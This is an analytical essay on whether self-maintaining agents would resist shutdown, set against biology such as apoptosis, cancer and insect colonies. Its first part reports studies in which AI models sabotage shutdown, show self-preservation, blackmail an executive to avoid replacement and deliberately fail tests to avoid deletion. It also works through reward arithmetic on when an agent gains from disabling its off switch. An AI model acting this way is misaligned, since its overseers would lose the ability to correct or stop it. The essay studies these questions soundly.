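Language models provide evidence about resistance in systems that make none of their own parts. People manufacture the chips and run the data centres.

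The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Chin, in May 2025 OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when the researchers had not told it to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they had. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions.

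The large drop suggests that o3 was often trying to follow its instructions. It had problems to finish, and in the first version nobody had told it that shutting down was more important. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda argued that unclear instructions explain much of the effect. Palisade tested this objection in October 2025 by telling models more clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. Resistance fell but persisted in most models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the original result.

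Palisade suggested that resistance could also come from training models on maths and coding problems by rewarding correct answers. This could teach a model to get around obstacles to an answer, including a shutdown, even if it isn't trying to survive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* warns against generalising too far from these tests and notes that the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

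More recent tests cover a wider range of situations. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and asked seven models to respond. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether a request came from their operator. In 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' conversations. Some models carried on after confirming that the request was genuine, and a common explanation was that the task came first.

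Biyani and colleagues also tested the models without the signature check. In a separate test on the command-line tasks, they hid fake shutdown requests in the files and other data the models read.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
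| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These results show why a definition of corrigibility has to specify who is entitled to give corrections. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but complied with every signed one on these tasks, so its behaviour looks more like caution about impostors than resistance. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. The tests don't show whether a model would try to prevent its operator from sending a request.

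*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) found much higher rates, because its scenarios were designed to put models under pressure. In each one, a simulated person left the model to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or hand its work to a replacement. Across 6,944 runs, the 15 models showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Self-preservation included protesting and then complying, but in 70% of the self-preservation cases the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

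Some comparisons help separate concern for a task from concern for survival. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory showed self-preservation in 10% of runs. The figure rose to 54% when its memory also held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. In another scenario, a cost cut would remove either the agent or an ordinary software tool. Models resisted at least as often when the tool would be removed (64% of runs) as when the agent would be (51%). These results fit the view that resistance comes from pursuing goals.

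Other results fit this view less well. Models deliberately failed a short knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence. When models faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of runs in which they resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12%. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, but some of this resistance probably has little to do with finishing a task.

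The tests show that resistance doesn't require biological autonomy. None of the models had it, so the tests can't show whether autonomy would make a system more likely to resist.

### Whether survival drives need natural selection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 article about Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The usual argument for this view is that natural selection gave animals strong drives to stay alive, because those that avoided death tended to leave more offspring, but an engineer can build a machine without those drives.

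This is a good reason to doubt that designed machines will value survival for its own sake. But it doesn't rebut Omohundro's argument, because an agent can value survival as a means with only a goal and enough foresight to see that being off would interfere with it. The tests also count against the strongest version of the view, since the models sometimes resisted even though their developers hadn't tried to give them a survival drive.

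People who hold the evolutionary view can reply that language models learn from text written by humans, who are products of natural selection. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, worry that an AI trained to imitate people could pick up human instincts for self-preservation. If so, a model's concern about deletion may ultimately come from evolution, even though the model didn't evolve. This could explain why some models try to avoid deletion when no task is at stake.

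If models learn self-preservation partly from their training text, changing that text should change the behavior. Chin describes some evidence that it does. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model could blackmail an executive to try to prevent its own replacement. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI had reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories may have given Claude a different character to imitate, or the training may simply have taught it that blackmail is wrong.

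## When a self-regulating agent has reason to avoid being switched off

A robot that keeps its own battery charged has something like hunger. Suppose this also gives it a goal of survival, so that it keeps trying different ways to stay charged. The second step of the argument is that it will then resist correction. For an agent that learns from reward, we can check this step with arithmetic, because the reward determines how much the agent would give up to keep running.

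### Reward as the relief of a need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an animal's rewards come from its body. They describe the body's state, H, by a list of variables such as blood sugar and temperature, each with a set point. The drive, which tracked only energy in Yoshida and Man's experiments, here combines the distances from all the set points:

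D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of a variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m are constants. With one variable and n equal to m, the drive is the distance from the set point. As in those experiments, the reward, r, comes from the fall in drive. If a meal takes an animal from 5 units below its set point to 2 units below, the reward is 3. The same meal is worth −3 to an animal already at its set point, because it overshoots by 3. Keramati and Gutkin choose n larger than m, and both greater than 1, so that food is worth more to a hungrier animal. With n = 4 and m = 3, for example, the meal is worth about 6.0 to an animal 5 units below its set point and about 8.2 to one 10 units below.

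An agent with this kind of reward can learn to act before anything goes wrong. Keramati and Gutkin apply the theory to an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

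*E. coli* can't foresee the steriliser, but an agent that learned like these animals might recognise signs that its operator was about to switch it off. It would try to prevent this only if being off increased its drive. It could learn that from its own experience only if someone had switched it off and back on before.

The theory doesn't help establish the first step of the argument. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) starts from the claim that the primary goal of all living beings is to survive and maintain fitness, then explains how an animal might learn to pursue that goal.

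### Four ways to score being off

In an illustrative case, a robot's battery is 5 units below its set point, and the robot has 100 steps left to run. If it stays on, it can gain one unit at each of the next five steps and then hold its charge. Its operator is about to switch it off permanently. The robot doesn't discount the future, so a reward in 100 steps counts as much as a reward now. How much reward would the robot give up to disable the switch?

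| How the designer scores the robot | Total if it stays on | Total if it goes off | Most it would pay to disable the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every step alive | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A penalty after each step equal to the drive, and nothing after shutdown | −10 | 0 | Nothing; it would pay up to 10 to be off |
| Drive reduction, with shutdown leaving the drive at 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Drive reduction, with being off counted as a deviation of 50 | 5 | −45 | 50 |

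The robot has the same battery and need for charge in all four cases. With a penalty for hunger, it prefers to be off, because shutting down would avoid the penalties of 4, 3, 2 and 1 that it receives on its way to the set point. If it couldn't find a charger, it would have even more reason to shut down.

When the reward is drive reduction and the robot doesn't discount, its gains and losses along the way cancel out. The total is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the most it would pay to disable the switch is

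D(off) − D(on)

where D(off) is the drive the designer assigns to being off and D(on) is the drive the robot would end with if it stayed on. If shutdown just freezes the drive, a fully charged robot has nothing to gain by resisting. If being off counts as a deviation of 50, even a fully charged robot would pay up to 50.

Resistance therefore depends on how the designer scores being off, which a need for charge doesn't determine. For an organism, Keramati and Gutkin suggest one way to set the score, which is to treat the drive as surprise, defined as −ln p(H), where p(H) is the probability of finding that kind of organism in state H. A drive of 50 then means the state is about 2 × 10⁻²² times as likely as the set point. Being dead would presumably score very high for a species that evolution has kept within narrow limits. But a household robot that its owner switches off every night spends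 much of its time off, so the same rule would give being off a low score.

Engineers also have a practical reason to use drive reduction. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several homeostatic rewards in simulated bodies and found that the reward based on the difference in drive worked best. They judged the rewards by how well the agents regulated themselves, so we can't infer from the result how such agents would treat an off switch.

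### What discounting changes

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that discounts future rewards and maximises its total drive reduction also minimises its total discounted deviation from the set point. We can see why by adding up the rewards over an unlimited future:

Σ γᵗrₜ = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗDₜ₊₁

Here γ is the discount factor. The starting drive, D₀, is fixed, so the agent can increase its total only by keeping later drives low. When γ is 1, the proof fails because the total depends only on the starting and final drives.

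Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a walk over a hill, where height stands for drive. If a walker loses as much reward on each climb as they gain on the matching descent, and doesn't discount future reward, every route between two points gives the same total. A walker who does discount future reward will hurry down and stay at the bottom as long as possible.

In the illustration, a discount factor of 0.99 lowers the most the robot would sacrifice to disable the switch from 100 to about 63 if it gets 1 per step, and from 50 to 49.9 if being off counts as a deviation of 50. Discounting instead raises this amount if the robot knows that it will go off for good after 100 steps whatever it does. Without discounting, its total is then −45 whether it goes off now or later, so it would sacrifice nothing to disable the switch. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total is still −45 if it goes off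 now, but about −13 if it runs for the 100 steps first, so it would sacrifice up to about 32 to delay the shutdown.

An agent that doesn't discount could let its battery run almost flat as long as it recharged in the end, so removing discounting for safety might make the agent worse at looking after itself. Yoshida and colleagues also note that the proof that these agents regulate themselves optimally requires discounting. Discounting helps the robot maintain itself, but it also gives the robot a reason to delay shutdown if its designer scores being off as a large deviation.

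### Whether being off is death

Some organisms can almost completely stop their metabolism and later restart it. When food runs short, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can form a spore with a tough coat and a nearly dry core. The spore has little or no detectable metabolism, but it can survive for decades and become active again when it detects certain nutrients. Many tardigrades, animals usually less than a millimetre long, survive drying by shrinking into a compact barrel shape. Some also survive long periods of freezing. In 2014, biologists in Japan revived two from Antarctic moss that had been frozen since 1983.

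Dormant spores and tardigrades challenge the idea that a living system falls apart once its own activity stops. But dormancy only slows the decay. A spore's DNA, for example, accumulates damage that the cell can't repair until it becomes active again. Organisms also have to prepare for dormancy. A spore takes hours to form, and many tardigrades die if they dry out too quickly.

Stored software doesn't decay in this way, which is part of Jaeger's contrast between algorithms and organisms. The disk that holds it may fail, but running the program would not have prevented that. People maintain the disk or copy the program to a new one.

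A robot that made and repaired its own parts would fall between these cases. If its seals dried out or its chemistry ran down, a long stop might destroy it. Engineers could give it a dormant state, but it might need time to prepare, as a tardigrade does. An emergency stop would then be more dangerous to the robot than a planned one, and it would have a reason to delay the operator until it was ready.

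Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest measuring how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it. Taking the lid off a glass jar is easy to reverse, while smashing the jar is not. By this measure, pausing a program is fairly easy to reverse, but stopping a self-maintaining robot without warning might be harder to undo.

### Pausing, deleting and changing the set point

If the robot in the illustration has a discount factor of 0.99 and being off counts as a deviation of 50, it would give up as much as 49.9 to avoid deletion. It would give up only about 4.8 to avoid a ten-step pause, because it would recover most of the loss when its operator switched it back on. If the pause froze its drive at 5, it would give up about 0.5, because it would lose only time. Both pause figures assume that the robot expects to be restarted.

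A self-regulating agent might even welcome some pauses. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of fever, which moves an animal's temperature away from its set point but helps it fight an infection. Their agents can accept a larger deviation for a while if this reduces the total deviation over time. Similarly, a robot that predicted a worn motor would fail might accept being switched off for an hour for repairs.

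A change of goals is a different kind of correction. Suppose the operator raises the robot's set point by 10 units, so that it needs 15 more units of charge instead of 5. If the robot judges the future by its present set point, it expects to end up 10 units too high, and without discounting it would give up as much as 10 units of drive reduction to prevent the change. If it judges the future by whatever set point is in force at the time, its drive rises by 10 and then falls by 15. The net fall is 5, the same as without the change, so it has no reason to resist.

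But the robot that accepts new set points has a reason to ask for ones that are easy to reach. If the operator lowered the set point to the battery's present level, the robot would get its reward of 5 at once, without finding a charger. If finding a charger took any effort, the robot would prefer to talk the operator into lowering it. Provoking a correction to avoid that effort would violate corrigibility, as would preventing a correction.

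### Agents that don't compare runs of different lengths

Designers might not need to find the right score for being off. Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is one possible course of the agent's operation up to shutdown. The agent might prefer finding three facts in a short run to finding two in an equally short run. But it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts it found in either.

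Having no preference between the two runs is different from finding them equally good, because no number of extra facts in either would settle the choice. If the agent had to choose between runs of different lengths, it would choose at random. Its preferences violate completeness, one of the assumptions of the shutdown theorems.

Consider an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or spend some effort blocking it:

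| | Chance of an early shutdown | Facts found in a short run | Facts found in a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 10 | 30 |
| Block the button | 10% | 8 | 28 |

An ordinary agent whose goal is to find facts would expect to find 20 if it left the button alone and 26 if it blocked it, so it would block the button. Thornley's agent only compares runs of the same length. It would find two fewer facts in both the short run and the long run if it blocked the button, so it leaves the button alone. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different run lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

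Thornley trains an agent this way by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and preventing it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. The agent does best by varying its choices at random. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked well with simple reinforcement learning agents. This training might be easier than teaching a machine everything that people count as resisting shutdown, because the designer doesn't have to get the agent's other preferences right.

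The proposal gives less assurance that the agent will accept other kinds of correction. If an operator rewrites the agent's goals without changing when it will shut down, the agent compares two runs of the same length and may well prefer to keep its old goals. Whether it objects to a pause depends on how the designer measures length. If an hour's pause leaves the final shutdown time unchanged, the agent could object to the lost work, although it wouldn't sacrifice anything to prevent permanent shutdown.

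### Whether such an agent could maintain itself

Even if Thornley's agent doesn't prefer a longer life, it may still be able to have biological autonomy, because it would have some reason to keep itself in good condition. A robot with a full battery may get more done in a run of any given length than one with a low battery, so it would recharge. But it would have no reason to step out of the way of a falling crate if being crushed counted as an early shutdown and the only benefit of moving was a longer run.

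The designer could solve this by measuring each run's length up to the moment the operator presses the button, and treating accidents and starvation as bad events within the run. If the operator pressed the button at step 100, a run in which the robot starved at step 10 would have the same length as one in which it worked until step 100. The robot could then prefer working to starving, and so look after itself, without caring when the operator pressed the button. But if the operator tried to stop it by cutting off its power supply, it might treat this as starvation and resist.

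If a robot like this made and repaired its own parts, it could be biologically autonomous for the same reason as a robot that maintains itself only to serve its principals. It could also be adaptive, since it could notice that it was running out of energy and act. Neither autonomy nor adaptivity requires a view about when someone should switch it off, and *E. coli* has no such view. Nobody has yet built such a robot, so we don't know whether these two kinds of preference would stay separate in practice.

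### Goals with an upper limit

Roland Pihlakas, an independent AI safety researcher, thinks homeostatic agents would be naturally easier to correct. His essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* argues that a homeostatic goal is bounded, so there can be too much as well as too little. An agent that needs to make 100 paperclips can rest once it has made them. If the designer also tells it to expect new set points, it has little reason to plan far ahead or to stop people from giving it different work.

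The illustration partly supports this. If the robot had 10,000 steps left and got 1 point for every step alive, it would give up as many as 10,000 points to disable its switch. With drive reduction and a deviation of 50 for being off, it would still give up no more than 50. But this limit depends on how the designer adds up the score over time. If the robot got a penalty equal to its drive at every step, including a penalty of 50 for each step it was off, it would give up as many as 4,990 points to avoid losing 100 steps. Pihlakas's essay acknowledges that a goal can have a limit at each moment and no limit over time, as with a need that returns every day.

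A bounded target also doesn't limit how much effort an agent might put into making sure the target is met. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin could guard the bin to raise the chance that they stay there from 99.99% to 99.9999%. It would then have a reason to stay on as long as anyone might disturb them. Pihlakas proposes giving the agent several needs, so that effort spent on one leaves the others further from their targets. Pihlakas adds that agents should neither resist new targets nor bring them about, and that researchers still have to work out and test the details.

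### Learning when to stop

None of this helps unless the agent treats its bounded goal as bounded. Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, tested whether agents do so in grid worlds with 25 open squares. In some worlds, an agent should eat as much as possible. In others, it gets a penalty for being too hungry or too full, and it may also have to balance food against drink or collect gold.

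Pihlakas trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each with three kinds of neural network, for about a million steps per trial. There were 100 trials. Pihlakas also ran GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, once in each world, and compared all of them with an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. These are the average scores when the layout of the world kept changing:

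| World | Random agent | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat enough but not too much | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Balance food and drink | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Balance food and drink, collect gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

The best algorithms and the language model learned almost perfectly to eat as much as possible, but did about as badly as the random agent when they had to stop in time. The handwritten rules did well, so the task was possible. When the layout stayed the same, the best trained agent improved to −72.91 in the world with a limit on food, which is still poor. Giving an agent a bounded goal therefore didn't reliably make it stop when it had eaten enough.

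In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid to see whether language models would do better when they only had to choose numbers. They ran GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku ten times each on four tasks, with 100 steps per run. Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target. With two quantities, they often did well at first but then started maximising one of them, even though overshooting the target reduced the reward.

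In one run, GPT-4o-mini added 15 units to a quantity that was already about 300 units above its target. It then added 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, and the quantity was 10,984 above its target. It kept the other quantity within a few units of its target for much of this time. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models neglected one of the quantities only sometimes, so losing track of a second goal can't fully explain the runaway behaviour.

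Both models are much weaker than current ones, which may do better. But if an agent starts treating a limited goal as an unlimited one, it may also gain the reasons to stay on that come with an unlimited goal. Neither set of experiments tested this, because none of the agents had an off switch. Pihlakas plans a benchmark in which some agents can change the goals of others, and the others can obstruct or trigger the changes.

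### A simulated animal without an off switch

Other experiments show that artificial agents can learn to regulate themselves well. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints to look for food. The robot had internal levels of two nutrients, red and blue, and its world contained ten balls of food for each. In the basic version, each level fell by 0.00015 at every step, and eating a ball raised the matching level by 0.1.

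The set point was 0 for both nutrients, and the robot died if either went above 1 or below −1. A run could last up to 60,000 steps (50 minutes of simulated time). A robot that started at its set point and never ate would last about 6,700 steps. The robot's main reward was 100 times the reduction in the squared distance between its nutrient levels and the set point, with small penalties for effort and bad posture.

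The robots learned to move their joints and find food without direct reward for walking. Yoshida and colleagues compared the robots' long-term diets with patterns biologists have seen in animals whose food has too much of one nutrient and too little of another. They reproduced three of these patterns by changing the robots' metabolism, and could shift the balance between nutrients by changing the weight of each need. This is good evidence that drive reduction can produce sustained self-maintenance, although the robots' limits were set from outside and the robots didn't make their own parts.

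Yoshida and colleagues didn't include an off switch or an operator, so their study doesn't show whether such robots would resist shutdown. A simple test based on their reward would use two switches. One would stop the robot's motors but leave its metabolism running. A robot at its set point would then slowly starve and lose about 200 points, before discounting, so it would have a reason to avoid that switch. The other would freeze the whole simulation, including the robot's nutrients, so the robot would lose no points.

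## How bodies correct and kill their own cells

A liver cell makes its own membrane, enzymes and ribosomes, much as *E. coli* does. Yet it will take itself apart if it receives certain signals from other cells or stops receiving others. If a liver cell has biological autonomy, some autonomous systems accept correction even when it kills them, and at least one premise of the argument is false. A defender of both premises could reply that only the whole animal is autonomous.

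### How a cell takes itself apart

The best-understood form of programmed cell death is apoptosis. Its main route runs through the mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. *A unified therapeutic theory for treating cancer via master regulators* describes most of the sequence:

1. The cell comes under stress, for example because radiation has damaged its DNA.
2. Proteins that respond to stress block protective proteins such as BCL-2 and activate two others, BAX and BAK.
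3. BAX and BAK make holes in the outer membranes of the mitochondria, and a protein called cytochrome c leaks out.
4. Cytochrome c helps to switch on caspases, enzymes that cut up other proteins.
5. The caspases dismantle the cell from inside and release another enzyme, which cuts up its DNA.
6. The dying cell displays a fatty molecule that living cells keep on the inner side of their membranes. Other cells respond to this "eat-me" signal by engulfing the remains.

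In *Not dead yet*, Green (2024) reviews evidence that some cells recover after their mitochondria leak, for instance when only a few mitochondria do so. Biologists long thought that such a leak always led to the cell's death, and *Mitochondrial permeability transition in redox homeostasis and ferroptosis* still calls it the point of no return.

Some of these deaths are self-regulation rather than correction, because a correction has to come from outside the cell. For example, a cell may kill itself when it detects damage to its own DNA. Deaths caused by other cells are clearer cases of correction. *BCL2i-Based Therapies and Emerging Resistance in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* explains that a protein on another cell can bind to a "death receptor" on the target's surface and switch on the target's caspases. Other cells can also stop supplying a signal that the target needs to stay alive.

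### Dying by default

In 1992 the biologist Martin Raff proposed that most animal cells kill themselves unless other cells keep signalling them to live. *When suicide can be good for your long-term health* (Highfield, 1992), in the *Daily Telegraph*, described this as a bold suggestion. Biologists already knew that some cells carried machinery for killing themselves. Raff suggested that this machinery is always ready to run and that signals from other cells hold it back, just as a train with a dead man's handle stops unless the driver keeps hold of it.

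In *Cells continuously want to kill themselves*, an interview recorded in 2000, Raff said that each cell receives some signals that favour death and others that favour life, and that the balance between them determines whether it dies. Raff's laboratory had shown in 1994 that cells could go through apoptosis without their nuclei. Such cells can't switch on new genes, so the machinery for apoptosis must already have been in place.

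In many parts of the developing vertebrate nervous system, about half the nerve cells die soon after they reach the tissue they will serve. The tissue releases a limited amount of a survival signal, and extra doses can rescue many of the cells. The limited supply helps match the number of nerve cells to the size of the tissue. As Raff explained in *Why cell death is important*, a cell in the wrong place also dies because it doesn't get the signals it needs, so no other cell has to find it.

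One exception to the rule is the fertilised mouse egg, which can develop for several days in a dish of salts and nutrients, with no other cells to keep it alive.

Raff says self-destruction is "what cells really want to do", while Green writes that "the instinct for survival is an inherent feature of all living things". Taken literally, Raff's remark contradicts the first premise and Green's supports it, but the biology behind them is compatible. A cell has machinery for repairing itself and machinery for taking itself apart, and signals from other cells affect which prevails. That makes it hard to say that all of a cell's behaviour is organised around survival.

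### Deaths in a developing worm

The best count of these deaths comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. In *The Embryonic Cell Lineage of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1983), Sulston, Schierenberg and colleagues watched living embryos and sketched their nuclei to follow the cells from fertilised egg to newly hatched larva. They counted 671 cells, of which 113 died in the hermaphrodite, the worm's self-fertilising form.

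Some cells also die after hatching. Over its whole development, a hermaphrodite produces 1,090 cells other than germ cells, and 131 of them, about 12%, die. *A High-Throughput Small Molecule Screen for C. elegans Linker Cell Death Inhibitors* gives this total and the male's, which is 147 out of 1,178.

The condemned cells can usually maintain themselves, so failed self-maintenance is not why they die. If a mutation disables the worm's cell-death machinery, the extra cells live. *Programmed Cell Death Modifies Neural Circuits and Tunes Intrinsic Behavior* reports that some of these "undead" nerve cells join working circuits, and that worms with two extra cells of one type reverse less often but for longer.

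These deaths are weaker evidence that cells accept correction, because the same 131 cells die in every normal *C. elegans* hermaphrodite. Sulston told The Scientist, in *Programmed to die*, that a cell's death was "absolutely determined by the origin of the cell". If so, most of these cells die by following an inherited programme, without needing correction from their neighbours.

Neighbouring cells do have some influence, however. Horvitz (2003), in *Worms, Life, and Death*, describes experiments in which biologists killed single cells with a laser and watched how the others developed. They found that interactions between cells matter a good deal in the worm's development, which is so regular partly because those interactions are regular. *Both the apoptotic suicide pathway and phagocytosis are required* describes a case of "assisted suicide" in the male worm, in which a cell starts to kill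 itself but dies only if another cell engulfs it.

### Cells that survive a death signal

A dose of a drug that triggers apoptosis often kills only some of the genetically identical cells that receive it. Green attributes this mainly to differences in how much of each relevant protein the cells contain. Two cells that have just formed by division have nearly the same amounts and are more likely to die at the same time than cells that have had time to diverge.

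In some surviving cells, the death signal never starts. Others start the process and then reverse it, or survive a level of caspase activity that would kill other cells.

Cells can also repair damage from another cell's attack. Killer lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, make holes in a target cell's membrane with a protein called perforin and send in enzymes that switch on the target's caspases. Calcium flows in through the holes and triggers repairs that can patch the membrane in time to save the cell.

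This obstructs a correction, but it is weak evidence of resistance in the AI safety sense. The repair system responds to calcium, which also flows in when a membrane tears by accident, and nothing suggests that it responds differently when the body is killing the cell.

When a cell survives an attempt to kill it, its caspases may already have caused some DNA damage, which can leave mutations. Green reports that cancer cells that survive such an attempt become better at invading other tissues for a while, and harder to kill with several kinds of drug.

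### Cancer as failed correction

Raff calls cancer "a social disease" because its cells survive where they should die and divide without the signals that normally permit division. The biologists Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg include resisting cell death and evading growth suppressors in their influential list of the hallmarks of cancer. Growth suppressors are the signals and proteins that stop a cell from dividing, which is a milder correction than killing it.

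Follicular lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, shows how a cell can come to resist death. In most cases, two chromosomes have swapped pieces, which puts the gene for BCL-2 next to a switch that is very active in these cells. The cells then make too much BCL-2, which stops death signals from opening holes in their mitochondria. The rest of the death machinery usually still works, so drugs that block BCL-2 can kill some cancers.

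Biologists have found tumours that lack parts of the cell's death programme, though as late as 2000 Raff said that nobody had found a cancer cell in which it was disabled. Many melanomas, for example, make little of a protein that cytochrome c needs to switch on caspases. But most cancer cells keep enough of the programme for drugs to trigger it, and many cancer drugs work this way.

Immune surveillance adds a second kind of correction, for cells that no longer respond to the signals around them. Killer lymphocytes kill cells that display fragments of abnormal proteins on their surfaces. People who take drugs to suppress their immune systems get several cancers more often, although viruses cause some of those cancers. Tumours can escape killer lymphocytes by displaying fewer fragments, but natural killer cells attack cells that lack the usual display.

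A cancer cell and its healthy neighbour both make and maintain their own parts, but the cancer cell has mutations that affect how it responds to other cells. Self-maintenance by itself therefore doesn't determine whether a cell accepts correction. The Institute of Cancer Research's *Socrates and apoptosis* instead interprets cancer as a return to the individualistic behaviour of single-celled life. In this view, healthy cells comply because they have given up some of their independence, and cancer cells take it back.

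Cancer also shows that a population of compliant cells can be unstable. A mutant cell that does not respond to death signals leaves more descendants in the body than its neighbours, at least until the body dies. Shkolnikov warned of this problem in adaptive software.

### Mitochondria and worker insects

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago, and they have since lost most of their independence. A human mitochondrion has 37 genes, only 13 of which code for proteins, while *E. coli* has over 4,000 genes. The mitochondrion needs more than a thousand kinds of protein, and the cell makes nearly all of them from genes in its nucleus.

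The cell also removes mitochondria that stop working. A healthy mitochondrion takes in a protein called PINK1 and breaks it down. A badly damaged one can't, so PINK1 builds up on its surface and marks it for destruction. The cell is correcting the mitochondrion by destroying it, but a mitochondrion no longer makes most of what it needs to maintain itself. It depends on the rest of the cell for these things, so it doesn't have organisational closure on its own.

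The editorial *'Inter-identities' in Life, Mind, and Society* summarises Militello's argument about how cells with nuclei move. Militello holds that these cells strictly control the movement of their components, including mitochondria, but the components don't necessarily lose all agency.

Worker bees have given up much less. A worker runs her own metabolism, finds food and defends herself, but the colony controls much of her life. Other workers fed her the diet that made her a worker instead of a queen, and chemicals from the queen help keep her from laying eggs. If she lays one anyway, another worker will usually eat it.

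A honeybee that dies from stinging sacrifices herself without another bee having to correct her. Some ants provide a closer parallel to programmed cell death. When a fungus infects a pupa of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus*, the pupa's smell changes, and workers pull it from its cocoon and spray it with poison. The pupa's own chemistry helps cause its death, much as a dying cell's "eat-me" signal causes its removal. But a pupa can't run away, so this is little evidence of whether an insect that could escape would flee.

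### Whether a body cell is still autonomous

Parts of a larger system may become correctable by losing their autonomy, as mitochondria seem to have done, or while keeping it, as worker bees seem to. The cells of an animal's body are a harder case. Arnellos, Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno (2013) offer a way to think about them in *Autonomy as a property that characterizes organisms among other multicellular systems*, by asking when a group of cells itself becomes autonomous. They assume that single-celled organisms are autonomous and compare three groups.

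*Nostoc punctiforme* is a bacterium that grows in chains. When nitrogen runs short, about 8% of the cells turn into a specialised type that captures nitrogen from the air and can never divide again. A protein called HetR drives the change. It also causes the cell to make PatS, which spreads to nearby cells and blocks HetR there, so the specialised cells are spaced along the chain. Arnellos and colleagues don't consider the chain autonomous, because this signal is the only control the group has over what its cells become.

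The alga *Volvox carteri* forms a ball of about 2,000 small swimming cells and 16 large reproductive ones. A cell's size determines which type it becomes. A cell less than 8 thousandths of a millimetre across when the embryo's cells finish dividing becomes a swimmer and never divides again. Signals from other cells don't affect the outcome, so the ball isn't autonomous either.

A sea urchin embryo passes the test. Its cells signal to one another throughout development, and many of the signals control the production of further signals. Within about three days, this signaling turns the embryo into a swimming larva with five main tissues. Arnellos and colleagues emphasize that this system of control can vary without disrupting the basic metabolism of the cells it directs.

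They describe a sea urchin's cells as "autonomous unicellular parts", but also say that a higher-order autonomous whole requires its parts to be more strongly subordinate. If both descriptions are right, a cell can be autonomous while other cells determine what it becomes and whether it lives, so the argument's conclusion is false for body cells.

The theory can also be read more strictly, because Arnellos and colleagues say that an autonomous system generates all the constraints it uses to manage its resources. A liver cell makes its own enzymes, but other cells make the survival signals that keep it from dismantling itself. If those signals are among the constraints it has to produce, the liver cell isn't autonomous.

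Montévil and Mossio's closure of constraints is a weaker requirement, because a system can meet it while depending on some outside constraints. A liver cell meets it, so whether the cell is a counterexample depends partly on which definition we adopt.

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* avoids some of this difficulty because it has both single-celled and multicellular phases, as *Inherency of Form and Function in Animal Development and Evolution* notes. Each amoeba lives alone in the soil and eats bacteria. When food runs out, amoebae release a chemical that attracts others, and thousands gather into a slug. The slug forms a stalk with spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die to build the stalk, and signals from other cells help determine which ones.

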